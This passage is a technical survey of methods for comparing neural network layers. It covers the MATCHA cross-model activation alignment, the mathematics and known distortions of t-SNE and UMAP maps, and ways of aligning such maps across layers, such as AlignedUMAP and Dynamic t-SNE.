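Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption on language models in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. Their method, MATCHA, predicts a target model's activations from a source model's activations at the last token of a prompt. For each target layer, it computes weights that add up to 1, mixes the source layers in those proportions, and passes the result through a feature map that all layers share. The weights form a grid that the analyst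 can read and can change from prompt to prompt.

They trained MATCHA on about a thousand conversations for each of 42 ordered pairs of models, drawn from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They also trained versions with the layer weights fixed in advance. One took each target layer's source from the same relative depth, so that layer 8 of 16 matched layer 16 of 32. Another turned CKA scores into a fixed mixture. The test was whether the predicted vector's nearest neighbour in the target model came from the same prompt:

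| Layer map | Similar size | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mixture (MATCHA) | 83.3% | 84.7% | 80.8% |
| Same relative depth | 72.7% | 75.7% | 68.6% |
| Fixed mixture from CKA | 54.4% | 63.4% | 56.7% |

The learned weights roughly matched layers by relative depth, but each target layer drew on several neighbouring source layers. Keeping only the largest weight in each row made the predictions substantially worse. Versions that used the same weights for every prompt also did worse, which suggests that the best layer map depends on the input.

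This is good evidence that several source layers together predict a target layer better than one does, but weaker evidence that the target layer's computation is spread over those source layers. Because MATCHA uses the same feature map at every depth, mixing layers may partly make up for the lack of a separate map for each. Sudakov and colleagues also cut the smaller weights from a map trained to use them all, which would hurt predictions even if a map trained on single layers from the start could do better. The gain was smaller in a practical test, where they applied a hallucination probe from the target model to mapped activations. For models of similar size, the probe's AUC, which measures how well it ranks cases (0.5 is chance), was 0.683 with MATCHA and 0.646 with relative depth.

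CKA may still be useful for finding similar layers, even though the CKA mixture performed poorly. Neighbouring layers often have nearly equal scores, so turning the scores into weights may have blended too many layers. These near-ties are also a reason to report the whole band of high-scoring layers instead of only the highest.

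## What t-SNE and UMAP preserve and distort

Similarity scores can't show which inputs moved or which groups formed, and a linear projection shows only two directions at a time. t-SNE and UMAP are popular because they are designed to fit the neighbourhoods of an entire layer into a single picture, or map. Both are nonlinear embeddings that give every input a position on the page, then adjust the positions to bring inputs that are neighbours in the layer close together in the map. *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (Draganov and Dohn, 2024) lists 45 papers that used one of these methods to inspect what a neural network had learned.

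### How t-SNE builds a map

t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008), first turns the distances in the layer into neighbour weights. The weight that input i gives to input j is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over all inputs except i, so i's weights add up to 1. The width σᵢ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. Suppose an input has only two others to choose from, at squared distances 1 and 4. With σᵢ = 1, their weights are 0.82 and 0.18.

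The analyst sets σᵢ indirectly by choosing a perplexity, typically between 5 and 50. Perplexity is defined as 2 to the power of the weights' entropy in bits, and is roughly the effective number of neighbours. It is 1.6 in the example and would be 2 if both weights were equal. The software searches for the σᵢ that gives each input the chosen perplexity. Because σᵢ is smaller for inputs in crowded regions than for those in sparse ones, this step removes most differences in density.

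The next step averages the two directions:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

Every input now has a total weight of at least 1/(2n), however isolated it is. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this rule because an outlier's position would otherwise have almost no effect on the result.

The map has weights of its own, which depend on the positions y:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹.

This function falls off more slowly than the one for the layer, to deal with what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be the same distance from each other, but on a flat page only three can. A page has too little room for all the inputs that are moderately far from each other, so t-SNE lets them sit much further apart than they are in the layer. Distances in the map are therefore not meant to be proportional to those in the layer.

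Finally, t-SNE looks for positions that minimise the KL divergence between the two sets of weights,

Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

This loss penalises placing neighbours far apart in the map more than placing distant points close together. A pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01 adds 0.23 to the loss, while a pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.1 adds −0.02. The second error raises the total loss only indirectly, because the q values sum to 1 and a higher q for one pair leaves less for the others.

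The software reduces the loss in small steps, moving each point against the gradient

4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ)(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹.

Two points attract each other if their weight in the layer is larger than their weight in the map, and repel if it is smaller. The points settle when these forces balance, which can happen in many arrangements, so the result depends on where the points start.

### How UMAP differs

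UMAP starts from a nearest-neighbour graph with k neighbours per input. As *UMAP* (2018) describes, the software gives a neighbour at distance d the weight

exp(−(d − ρᵢ) / σᵢ),

where ρᵢ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and σᵢ makes the k weights add up to log₂ k. All other inputs get a weight of 0. With k = 3 and neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 1, 0.41 and 0.17. They would be exactly the same at distances 10, 20 and 30, or at 101, 102 and 103. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, even if it is very far away.

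If i gives j the weight a, and j gives i the weight b, the link between them gets the weight v = a + b − ab. The corresponding weight in the map is

w = 1 / (1 + α‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²ᵝ).

The software fits α and β to a setting called min-dist, which controls how tightly points can pack together. The other main setting is k, and increasing it captures broader structure but less fine detail.

UMAP's loss is a cross-entropy. Leaving out the terms that don't depend on the map, it is

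−Σ [vᵢⱼ log wᵢⱼ + (1 − vᵢⱼ) log(1 − wᵢⱼ)].

The first term pulls neighbours together, and the second pushes other pairs apart. *Probabilistic Foundations of Fuzzy Simplicial Sets for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) derives this loss by treating the links as independent.

Computing the second term for every pair would take too long for a large dataset, so UMAP uses negative sampling. Each time it pulls two linked points together, it picks a few points at random and pushes one of the linked points away from them. This also changes the map. According to *From t-SNE to UMAP with Contrastive Learning* (Damrich, Böhm and colleagues, 2022), negative sampling cuts the repulsion to about m/n of what the stated loss implies, where m is the number of random picks and n the number of inputs. With 5 picks and 10,000 inputs, that is 0.05%.

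Damrich and colleagues also showed that UMAP's clusters are tighter than t-SNE's because UMAP uses negative sampling. They varied one constant in the loss to produce a series of maps of the same handwritten digits. The clusters ranged from loose and overlapping to so compact that they began to merge, with maps resembling those of t-SNE and UMAP in between. The width of the white space around a cluster therefore depends partly on the algorithm.

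*Statistical embedding* (2021) notes that t-SNE starts from random positions by default, while UMAP computes its starting layout from the neighbour graph. In both methods, the starting layout strongly influences the large-scale arrangement. If t-SNE and UMAP maps of the same layer position the clusters differently, the starting layouts may be the reason.

### Every position depends on the whole dataset

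Whereas a linear projection applies a fixed matrix to each input separately, t-SNE and UMAP position all the inputs jointly. Each input's position depends on its neighbours' positions and on repulsion from points across the map, so adding, removing or changing some inputs can move all the others.

Draganov and Dohn demonstrate this with a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. Adding 10 or 20 points on the surface of the sheet didn't change its shape, but it changed the UMAP map considerably, while the PCA picture stayed the same. In another test, they added a line of points sticking out of a flat sheet at a right angle. This did change the shape, and PCA showed it, but the UMAP map looked much the same.

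*Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* gives an example from the handwritten-digit classifier described earlier, which learned to recognise 1s at epoch 14. Between epochs 13 and 14, only the 1s changed significantly in the softmax layer, yet every point moved dramatically in the t-SNE and UMAP maps. In the UMAP map, the 1s went from a cluster at the bottom to a new tentacle-like shape, which a viewer would notice only on careful inspection.

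The maps also changed when the network hardly did. The classifier began to stabilise around epoch 30, but the maps for epochs 30, 31 and 32 looked quite different, and this continued up to epoch 99. Both cases violate data-visual correspondence. The maps moved this much partly because the software fitted each epoch's map separately. Tying each map to the previous one reduces the unnecessary movement.

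### The same map from strong and weak clusters

t-SNE ignores any constant added to all the squared distances. In the earlier example, an input had two others at squared distances 1 and 4, with weights of 0.82 and 0.18. Adding 100 makes the squared distances 101 and 104. With σᵢ = 1, this multiplies both terms in the formula for p(j|i) by e⁻⁵⁰, which cancels out, so the weights remain 0.82 and 0.18. Their perplexity is also unchanged, so the search arrives at the same σᵢ.

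The distances were 1 and 2 and are now about 10.05 and 10.20, so their ratio has fallen from 2 to about 1.015. If the smaller distance separates inputs in the same cluster and the larger one separates inputs in different clusters, the clusters have almost disappeared, even though the t-SNE map is the same as before.

Such a shift can happen in a real layer. Suppose each input had its own neuron, which had activation √50 for that input and 0 for all others. Any two inputs would differ by √50 in two neurons, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance. Independent noise has nearly the same effect in a wide layer. With a variance of 0.05 in each of 1,000 neurons, it adds about 100 to every squared distance. Because t-SNE ignores the shift, it can recover groups that noise has obscured, but the map doesn't show how weak those groups are relative to the noise.

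Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, turned this property into several theorems. They measure separation with the silhouette score. For each input, it compares a, the average distance to the rest of its own cluster, with b, the average distance to the nearest other cluster:

(b − a) / max(a, b).

The average over all inputs is near 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 for barely separated ones. In the example, it falls from 0.5 to about 0.015.

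Their first theorem proves that for any dataset divided into clusters, and any fraction ε above 0 and up to 1, there is another dataset with a silhouette score ε times as large but exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. A possible map is any arrangement in which the forces balance. Even a map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 could have come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0.

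Bergam and colleagues also constructed such an impostor for a real dataset of gene activity in 2,638 cells. The clusters in the impostor data were much less separated than those in the original, but the two t-SNE maps were practically indistinguishable. The impostor kept the order of all the distances, so every cell had the same nearest neighbours in both datasets.

The same trick shows that nearly identical data can produce different maps. If we add a huge constant to all the squared distances in two unrelated datasets with the same number of inputs, then rescale, all inputs in each dataset become almost equally far apart. The two sets of distances now nearly match, yet each dataset keeps its original t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues proved that any two maps t-SNE can produce from the same number of inputs can come from datasets whose distances differ by an arbitrarily small amount. They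 demonstrated this by changing the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by no more than 1%, which produced strikingly different maps.

This matters for neural networks because distances between high-dimensional vectors are often nearly equal. Reducing the layer with PCA first breaks the exact invariance, but in tests on two clusters in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still found similar maps for data with very different cluster strengths. Before trusting a map, the analyst can compare typical distances within and between the apparent groups.

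UMAP has similar weaknesses. As its formula shows, adding a constant to all the unsquared distances doesn't change its neighbour weights. When Bergam and colleagues ran it on the cell data and the impostor, the two maps had qualitatively the same clusters, though in different positions. UMAP was also extremely unstable on the nearly equidistant points.

Earlier theorems are more favourable to t-SNE. Linderman and Steinerberger, and separately Arora, Hu and Kothari, proved that t-SNE produces well-separated clusters if the clusters in the data are separated enough. This doesn't conflict with the newer results, because the theorems don't rule out clusters in the map when the layer has no strong clusters. t-SNE can also miss clear clusters. Yang, Chen and Corander found real datasets where this happened even after they tuned its settings, though those datasets didn't meet the theorems' separation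 conditions.

### Inserted points and hidden outliers

One extra data point can make the clusters disappear from a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters clearly. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the two clusters were no longer visible in the t-SNE map, though the PCA plot hardly changed.

This happens because, in high-dimensional space, the added mean is the nearest neighbour of most other points. If each of the 2,000 coordinates has a variance of 1 within a cluster, two points in the same cluster are typically about √4,000 ≈ 63 apart, but the mean is only about √2,000 ≈ 45 from each point, plus a little for the gap between the clusters. The added point therefore takes weight away from the links within each cluster, and at a perplexity of 1 it takes all of it. Adding one such point affected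 UMAP less, but adding several changed the shapes of its clusters significantly.

Added points can also distort t-SNE maps of language-model representations. Bergam and colleagues used RoBERTa to turn 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics into 1,024-dimensional vectors. Adding 220 points designed to attract neighbour weight halved the silhouette score of the original articles in the t-SNE map. An analyst can look for such points by counting how often each point appears among the nearest neighbours of the others.

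Adding 1,100 distant outliers to the same articles did not harm the clusters, but t-SNE can make outliers look ordinary. It gives every input a total weight of at least 1/(2n), so even an outlier extremely far from everything else in the layer has to sit fairly close to some other points in the map to match that weight.

Bergam and colleagues proved a limit on how isolated a point can look in a t-SNE map. In a large dataset, the gap between one point and the rest can't be more than about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest (or 3.3 map units, if that diameter is below 1). In practice, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times the diameter. In a sample of 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the others, whereas PCA kept most of the fraudulent ones apart. A token with massive activations could likewise look like an ordinary member of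 a cluster.

### Jumps between and within clusters

Even without outliers or inserted points, a small change in an input can move its point a long way in the map. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, studied this by holding the existing points still, adding one new input and finding the map position that minimises the new point's loss. Repeating this for different inputs gives a function from activations to map positions, which t-SNE and UMAP otherwise lack.

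The method assumes that adding one input hardly affects the others. On four simulated and real datasets, deleting a point changed the rest of the map by 3% to 7%, relative to its overall size. The assumption was reasonable for typical points in those datasets, but it can fail badly, as it did for the point that Bergam and colleagues placed at the mean.

Liu and colleagues ran t-SNE on 500 points from two overlapping clouds. The data were already two-dimensional, so t-SNE didn't have to discard any dimensions. They then moved a new input in a straight line from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other. Between 47% and 48% of the way along, its best position in the t-SNE map jumped from one cluster to the other. They call this an overconfidence-inducing discontinuity, because inputs that lie between two groups appear to belong firmly to one.

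They also derived the force behind the jump. Suppose the two clusters are far apart in the map, centred at θ and −θ, and the new point is at y, near the middle. The force on it is approximately

(y∥ − y⊥ + εθ) / ‖θ‖²,

where y∥ is the part of y along the line between the clusters, y⊥ is the part at right angles to it, and ε measures how much more similar the input is to the first cluster. The −y⊥ term pulls the point onto the line. The y∥ term pushes it away from the middle, and more strongly the further it has moved. A tiny ε is therefore enough to decide which cluster it joins.

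The other kind of jump, a fracture-inducing discontinuity, breaks a group into small false clusters. It happens when the perplexity is too low, because the loss then has many shallow local minima where points get stuck, as in the same experiment with a perplexity of 5. Liu and colleagues measure the problem with a singularity score, which is high where an infinitesimal change in the input could move the embedded point a long way. They recommend raising the perplexity until the highest scores stop falling rapidly. Raising it much further can merge real clusters and hide fine structure.

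Overconfident placement also occurs with network activations. Liu and colleagues took a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and mapped its features for CIFAR-10 test images together with photographs of textures, which belong to none of its ten classes. Some textures landed inside compact clusters of deer, trucks and automobiles. The original features of these textures resembled those of both datasets, so the map made their membership look more certain than it was.

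To find misplaced points, they moved each input moderately and measured how far its point moved in the map. This perturbation score distinguished the misplaced textures from the real members of the three clusters with an average AUC of 0.75 (0.5 is chance). It can help an analyst decide which points to inspect, but it will miss some misplaced points.

### Judging a network by its map

The same loss of intermediate cases can hide which classes a network confuses. At epochs 5 and 10, the Fashion-MNIST classifier had a three-way confusion among sandals, sneakers and ankle boots, which later became two-way confusions. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* reports that the linear projection showed the three-way confusion as points near the middle of the triangle. UMAP grouped the three classes together but did not distinguish three-way from two-way confusion. t-SNE wrongly separated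 the classes, possibly because of poorly chosen settings.

Researchers often take clear clusters in a map as evidence that a network has learned good features. Draganov and Dohn tested this informally by training an image classifier on handwritten digits and making t-SNE and UMAP maps of its last convolutional layer at four points in training. The network's accuracy was above 90% at three of these points and 72% at the fourth. They asked colleagues to pick out the least accurate version from the maps, and about half chose correctly.

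Random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time, so the maps may have carried some information. Draganov and Dohn don't say how many people they asked. The test also compares a map of one layer with the accuracy of the whole network. The 72% network might have separated the digits well in that layer but made poor use of that separation in later ones. A linear classifier trained on the layer's activations would have shown how well the layer separated the digits. The result is still a good reason not to estimate a network's accuracy from such a map.

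### Which readings are defensible

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers that used dimensionality reduction to explore data visually. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. Across all methods, 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice. Jeon and colleagues concluded from earlier benchmarks and user studies that t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for identifying neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for judging distances between points or clusters, the density of clusters, or how well known classes separate.

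Many of the papers that Jeon and colleagues reviewed used t-SNE or UMAP for tasks they don't suit. One such task, judging class separation, is particularly relevant here because it is a common way to explain a classifier's behaviour, as Jeon and colleagues note. They counted mismatches between methods and tasks, not false conclusions, so some of the papers may still have reached correct conclusions.

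Studies disagree about how well t-SNE shows outliers. Jeon and colleagues rely partly on a user study in which people identified outliers better with t-SNE and UMAP than with PCA, while Bergam and colleagues show that t-SNE can hide extreme outliers completely. Both findings can be true, since a map may make a stray point near a cluster easy to see but still pull a very distant one into the cluster. Measuring distances in the full activations is a more reliable way to find outliers in a layer.

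Taken together, the evidence supports using a map to find possible neighbours and groups, and little else without further checks:

| Reading of the map | Defensible? | What to check in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| These inputs are probably neighbours | Yes, as a lead | Their nearest neighbours in the full activations |
| These inputs may form a group | Yes, as a hypothesis | Distances within and between the groups |
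| A wide gap means strong separation | No | Silhouette score, or a linear classifier tested on new inputs |
| Cluster A is closer to B than to C | No | Distances between the cluster means |
| This cluster is more tightly packed | No | Average distance within each cluster |
| No inputs lie between these classes | No | A linear projection chosen to show those classes |
| The layer has no extreme outliers | No | Each input's distance to its nearest neighbours |
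| The points moved, so the layer changed | No | Distances between the same inputs before and after |

Even the neighbourhoods in a map need to be checked against the layer. Bergam and colleagues cite a theorem by Snoeck, Bergam and Verma which implies that any method for drawing data in a fixed small number of dimensions must misrepresent the neighbourhoods of almost all datasets. A map will therefore usually separate some inputs that are neighbours in the layer, or place together some that are not.

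## Aligning t-SNE and UMAP maps across layers

t-SNE maps fitted separately to layers 4 and 5 don't share a coordinate system. The t-SNE and UMAP losses depend only on the distances between points in the map, so rotating, flipping or shifting a finished map doesn't change its loss. The second fit may also arrange the same clusters differently. An input can therefore move from the top left of one map to the bottom right of the next while keeping all its neighbours.

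Cantareira and Paulovich (2020), in *A Generic Model for Projection Alignment Applied to Neural Network Visualization*, used UMAP to map the activations of 2,000 handwritten digits in the last two hidden layers of a small image network. The activations in the two layers were quite similar, but groups of digits changed places between the maps.

Some questions don't need aligned maps. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) uses PCA, t-SNE and UMAP to plot how Qwen2-7B-Instruct represents the same maths problems in different languages. The languages form separate clusters near the input and output and mix in the middle layers. A viewer can see this in each map on its own, because it depends on which points are grouped together, not on where they are in the map. An analyst can also compare two unaligned maps by highlighting the same inputs in both,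 as *TopoAlign* (2026) does for groups of words at layers 3 and 12 of BERT. Interpreting a point's path across several maps does require alignment.

### Shared starting layouts and rotations

The simplest way to align the maps is to start each one from the same layout, but this is often not enough. Rauber, Falcão and Telea (2016), in *Visualizing Time-Dependent Data Using Dynamic t-SNE*, generated ten clusters in 100 dimensions and made them tighter over ten steps. Although the clusters changed in no other way, they kept switching places in t-SNE maps that all started from the same random layout.

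Starting each layer's map from the previous layer's finished map creates a different problem. Rauber and colleagues tried this on 100 identical copies of one layer's activations. The map for the 50th copy looked clearly different from the first, because each fit continued the optimisation where the last had stopped. With real layers, an analyst could mistake this for a change in the network. The starting layout can also hide real changes, because t-SNE's forces fade with distance in the map and an input may start too far from its new neighbours to reach them.

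One can also compute each map separately, then use orthogonal Procrustes to rotate one onto the next. umap-learn's *How to use AlignedUMAP* lists this as a simple approach. It corrects the orientation but can't rearrange the clusters within a map. Suppose one map has four equally large, unconnected clusters in the order A, B, C, D, and the next has them in the order A, C, B, D. Both orders can fit the data equally well, but no rotation or reflection turns one into the other. Procrustes also failed to correct the mismatch that Cantareira and Paulovich found. UMAP Tour, the subject of the next section, rotates embeddings that have more than two dimensions.

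### One map of all the layers

The analyst can also stack the layers' matrices and fit a single map, in which each input appears once per layer and all points share coordinates. The layers must have the same width to be stacked, and they must also share axes for distances between rows from different layers to be meaningful. Layers of the residual stream meet both conditions, but two ordinary hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each meet only the first.

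Even in the residual stream, each layer can become its own island because vectors get longer with depth. In this invented example, layer S is layer R doubled:

| Input | Layer R | Layer S |
|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | (20, 0) |
| B | (10, 1) | (20, 2) |
| C | (10, 2) | (20, 4) |

Inputs are at most 2 apart within R and at most 4 apart within S, but every point in R is at least 10 from every point in S. With two neighbours per point, every link stays within one layer, and UMAP draws two islands even though the inputs have the same arrangement in both. Centring each layer and dividing it by its Frobenius norm makes each input's points in R and S coincide. Centring also removes any constant vector that a layer adds to every input, which can also cause islands.

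Islands can reflect a real difference, but this needs evidence from outside the map. In *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment*, Du, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared brain recordings with an image model's representations of the same 200 pictures. For each of several layers, they trained linear maps into a common space and fitted one UMAP map to both sources together. The sources formed separate clusters at early and final layers and mixed at intermediate ones. The accuracy of matching recordings to pictures peaked at the layer where the sources mixed most. This accuracy doesn't depend on UMAP, so it is stronger evidence than the islands. Training compared only the directions of vectors, so a difference in length could also have separated the sources if UMAP used ordinary distances.

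Stacking works well for following one layer through training, since its width never changes. In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues stacked the activations of a digit classifier's last hidden layer from six times during training, for a total of 12,000 points. t-SNE placed points from early epochs near the centre and those from later epochs further out, although it was not given their order.

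However, the computation needed for exact t-SNE grows with the square of the number of points, so one map of 36 stacked layers takes about 36 times as much computation as 36 separate maps. Hiding all but one layer to reduce clutter also leaves misleading gaps where the other layers' points were. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) found that a few outliers in UMAP maps of LLaMa's hidden states sometimes squeezed nearly all the other points into a small area.

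### Penalising movement

The most flexible remedy is to fit all the maps at once and penalise movement of the same input between them. The joint loss is

C = Σ_ℓ C_ℓ + λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ ‖yᵢ(ℓ) − yᵢ(ℓ+1)‖²,

where C_ℓ is the ordinary t-SNE or UMAP loss for layer ℓ and yᵢ(ℓ) is the position of input i in that layer's map. The second sum adds up the squared displacements between consecutive maps, and the weight λ sets how much they count. The layers can have different widths, because the penalty compares only positions in the maps.

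Rauber and colleagues introduced dynamic t-SNE, which uses this loss with λ divided by twice the number of inputs. At each step, the penalty pulls a point towards the midpoint between its positions in the previous and next maps. They considered allowing more movement for inputs whose activations had changed more, but decided against it because rotating all the activations would then allow large movements in the map, even though a rotation leaves every distance between inputs unchanged.

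AlignedUMAP, part of the umap-learn software, does the same for UMAP. It has three main inputs besides the data and UMAP's usual settings:

- The relations specify which row of one dataset corresponds to which row of the next. For layers, each row number simply corresponds to itself.
- The regularisation strength is the weight λ. umap-learn warns that larger values improve alignment at the expense of the individual maps.
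- The window size sets how many maps before and after a given map can pull on it.

In Debian's copy of the source code, the pull is proportional to the displacement and weakens with distance in the sequence. A map two steps away has 0.37 times the weight of an adjacent map, and a map three steps away has 0.14 times. The loop stops one map short in the forward direction, so a window of 2 covers two earlier maps but only one later map. The software applies the pull every time it moves a point towards a neighbour or away from a random point. The same λ can therefore have very different effects in AlignedUMAP and Dynamic t-SNE.

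Cantareira and Paulovich pull each point towards its average position across all the maps. This makes distant layers easier to compare, but when the layers change gradually, it also pulls the first and last ones towards the middle of that change. Their method rescales the pull to match the overall size of the layer's own gradient, then weights the two by λ and 1 − λ. Setting λ to 0.1 therefore has a similar effect for different losses.

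Joint t-SNE (2021) makes the penalty depend on the data. It finds pairs of points whose surroundings in the neighbour graph are similar in both datasets, and penalises changes in the vector from one point to the other in the map. This leaves points whose neighbourhoods have changed freer to move.

### False motion and false stability

A larger weight shrinks the displayed movement whether or not the data moved. Suppose an input's best position on a line is 0 in one layer's map and 6 in the next, and each layer's loss is the squared distance from its best position. Minimising the joint loss gives a displayed movement of 6/(1 + 2λ):

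| λ | Position in first map | Position in second map | Displayed movement | Sum of layer losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 2.86 | 3.14 | 0.29 | 16.3 |

The best positions might be 6 apart because the input has new neighbours, or because the software happened to put an unchanged cluster somewhere else. The penalty shrinks the movement by the same factor in both cases. If λ is too low, the maps show movement that doesn't correspond to any change in the layer (false motion), and if it is too high, they hide real changes (false stability).

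Unlike in this example, many layouts fit a layer about equally well under real t-SNE and UMAP losses. If the representation hasn't changed between two layers, the joint fit can often use the same layout for both, which removes the movement without raising either layer's loss. If an input has new neighbours, it can stay in place only if those neighbours move to it or one of the maps misplaces it. The analyst can therefore learn something from how much worse the fit to each layer gets as the weight increases.

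In Dynamic t-SNE's test on the ten tightening clusters, the clusters jumped around at λ = 0. At λ = 0.1, they stayed in place and became more compact, as they should have. But Rauber and colleagues point out that clear separation in later maps can induce better separation in earlier ones. In a neural network, an early layer could therefore seem to separate two classes only because a later layer does.

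### Choosing the weight

Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *2-MAP*, propose an automatic way to set the weight for two UMAP maps. Their penalty uses the plain distance between an input's two positions instead of its square. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run ordinary UMAP ten times on each dataset from random starts, and record the mean and standard deviation of the cost.
2. Fit the two maps jointly with a weight of 0.1.
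3. If the joint maps cost more than the mean plus one standard deviation, divide the weight by ten and fit them again. Otherwise, stop.

An aligned map should fit its layer about as well as an ordinary UMAP map does. UMAP's full loss would make this comparison unreliable, because it can keep falling as unconnected clusters drift apart. Liu and colleagues therefore compare a cost that counts only pairs linked in the neighbour graph, though the fitting still uses unlinked pairs too. As a result, the check can't detect false neighbours, which are unlinked inputs that the map places close together. The cost is also computed over all the inputs together, so a map could misplace a small group and still pass.

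When the two datasets were unrelated, one consisting of four clusters and the other a random walk, the procedure appropriately accepted only tiny weights, which left the maps practically unaligned. A weight of 0.01 aligned them better but misrepresented the data.

Liu and colleagues also compared the last two layers of ResNet-50, an image network they had trained to distinguish car models. On the training images, the aligned maps highlighted pairs of similar cars whose clusters nearly merged in the earlier layer and separated in the later one. The images between the clusters showed the cars from angles at which they looked especially similar. On the validation images, the layers differed too much for the procedure to align the maps, so movement between those maps can't be interpreted. To align more than two maps, the method fits the first two together, then adds one at a time while holding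 the previous one fixed.

The analyst can try a range of weights, starting at zero and then increasing in tenfold steps, and record at each one how far the points move and how many of each input's neighbours in the map are also its neighbours in the full activations. Movement was probably false if it vanishes while the neighbourhoods stay intact, and is more likely to be real if it persists until they deteriorate. Measuring each class or group separately helps, since an average can hide a few inputs that changed a lot.

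Two controls can narrow the range of acceptable weights. The first aligns two copies of one layer, each with a little independent noise. The layer hasn't changed, so any large movement of the points shows that the weight is too low. The second aligns a layer with a row-shuffled copy of the next layer, so that each row has the wrong partner. If the points still barely move, the weight is high enough to produce stability by itself.

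### Trails, vector fields and training

Aligned maps can show each input's path through the network. Rauber and colleagues drew these paths for 2,000 handwritten digits in a network with four hidden layers. They started each later layer's map from the finished map of the first layer, joined each digit's four positions into a trail, and bundled similar trails to reduce clutter. The clusters stayed in nearly the same places, and only a few trails ran from one cluster to another. Rauber and colleagues concluded that the first layer already separated the digits well and that later layers mainly made the clusters tighter.

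The conclusion about the first layer doesn't depend on the alignment, because its clusters were visible before the other maps existed. But the network may not have created those clusters, since in a t-SNE map of the raw images, an average of 89% of each digit's six nearest neighbours already belonged to its class. The small number of trails between clusters is weaker evidence, because the shared starting layout tends to keep points where they are.

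With many layers, even bundled trails become cluttered. Cantareira, Etemad and Paulovich (2020), in *Exploring Neural Network Hidden Layer Activity Using Vector Fields*, summarised them as a field of arrows showing the typical direction and speed of movement in each part of the map. They fitted the field by balancing its smoothness against its match to the trails. In MobileNetV2, an image classifier, they aligned the UMAP maps of six layers for 1,000 photographs in ten classes. The classes started mixed in the centre, separated slowly, and spread outwards in the last two maps. Short arrows don't necessarily mean that little moved, since the arrows near the centre were short because points moved in all directions and cancelled each other out.

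The field also helps to find inputs that move against the general flow. In a digit classifier that Cantareira and colleagues followed through training, one handwritten 7 moved from the centre to a group of 2s, then to the 1s, and finally to the other 7s. They used a weight of 0.1 throughout and warn that forced alignment can distort the maps. Such a path is a good reason to inspect the image and its neighbours in the full activations, but it doesn't by itself show that the network changed its treatment of the image three times.

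*NeuroMapper* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a browser tool that uses AlignedUMAP to show the blocks of a ResNet-50 classifier during training. It aligns the epochs of each block but not the blocks with each other, so a user can follow a point through training within one block but can't interpret a difference in its position between two blocks. To help users compare blocks, the tool highlights the same image in all of them. In an overfitted model, single classes broke up into several clusters, which Zhou and colleagues suggest could help users recognise overfitting. UMAP can also split groups by itself, so accuracy on held-out images is a safer test.

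### Aligned maps of language models

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied AlignedUMAP to every layer of Qwen3-4B while the model added three ten-digit numbers. Up to layer 23, the points formed ten large clusters, one for each value of the digit the model had just written, and each contained ten smaller clusters. At layer 24 the clusters collapsed into an ellipse, which gradually split into separate curves. Each curve contained problems in which the sum of the digits in the current column, ignoring any carry, ended in the same digit.

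Probes trained on each layer's activations also provide evidence of the change at layer 24. They could barely identify the next digit before that layer and became much more accurate there.

The gaps between the curves are less trustworthy. When Wen and colleagues fitted UMAP to the final layer separately, the curves joined into one continuous shape. They attribute the gaps to the movement penalty, which kept points close to their positions in the early clusters. This is a plausible case of false stability, but a separate UMAP map can also join or split curves, so it isn't a neutral reference. Refitting the aligned maps with a range of penalty weights would be a more direct test. If the penalty causes the gaps, they should close as its weight falls.

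*LayerFlow* (Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that draws AlignedUMAP and PCA views of BERT's layers, with measures of each view's errors. A computational linguist used it to study different occurrences of the same word. For "strike", AlignedUMAP produced three clusters that mostly matched the neighbourhoods in the full activations, while PCA often separated nearest neighbours. For "cell", PCA scored better and distinguished biological cells from prison cells along one axis.

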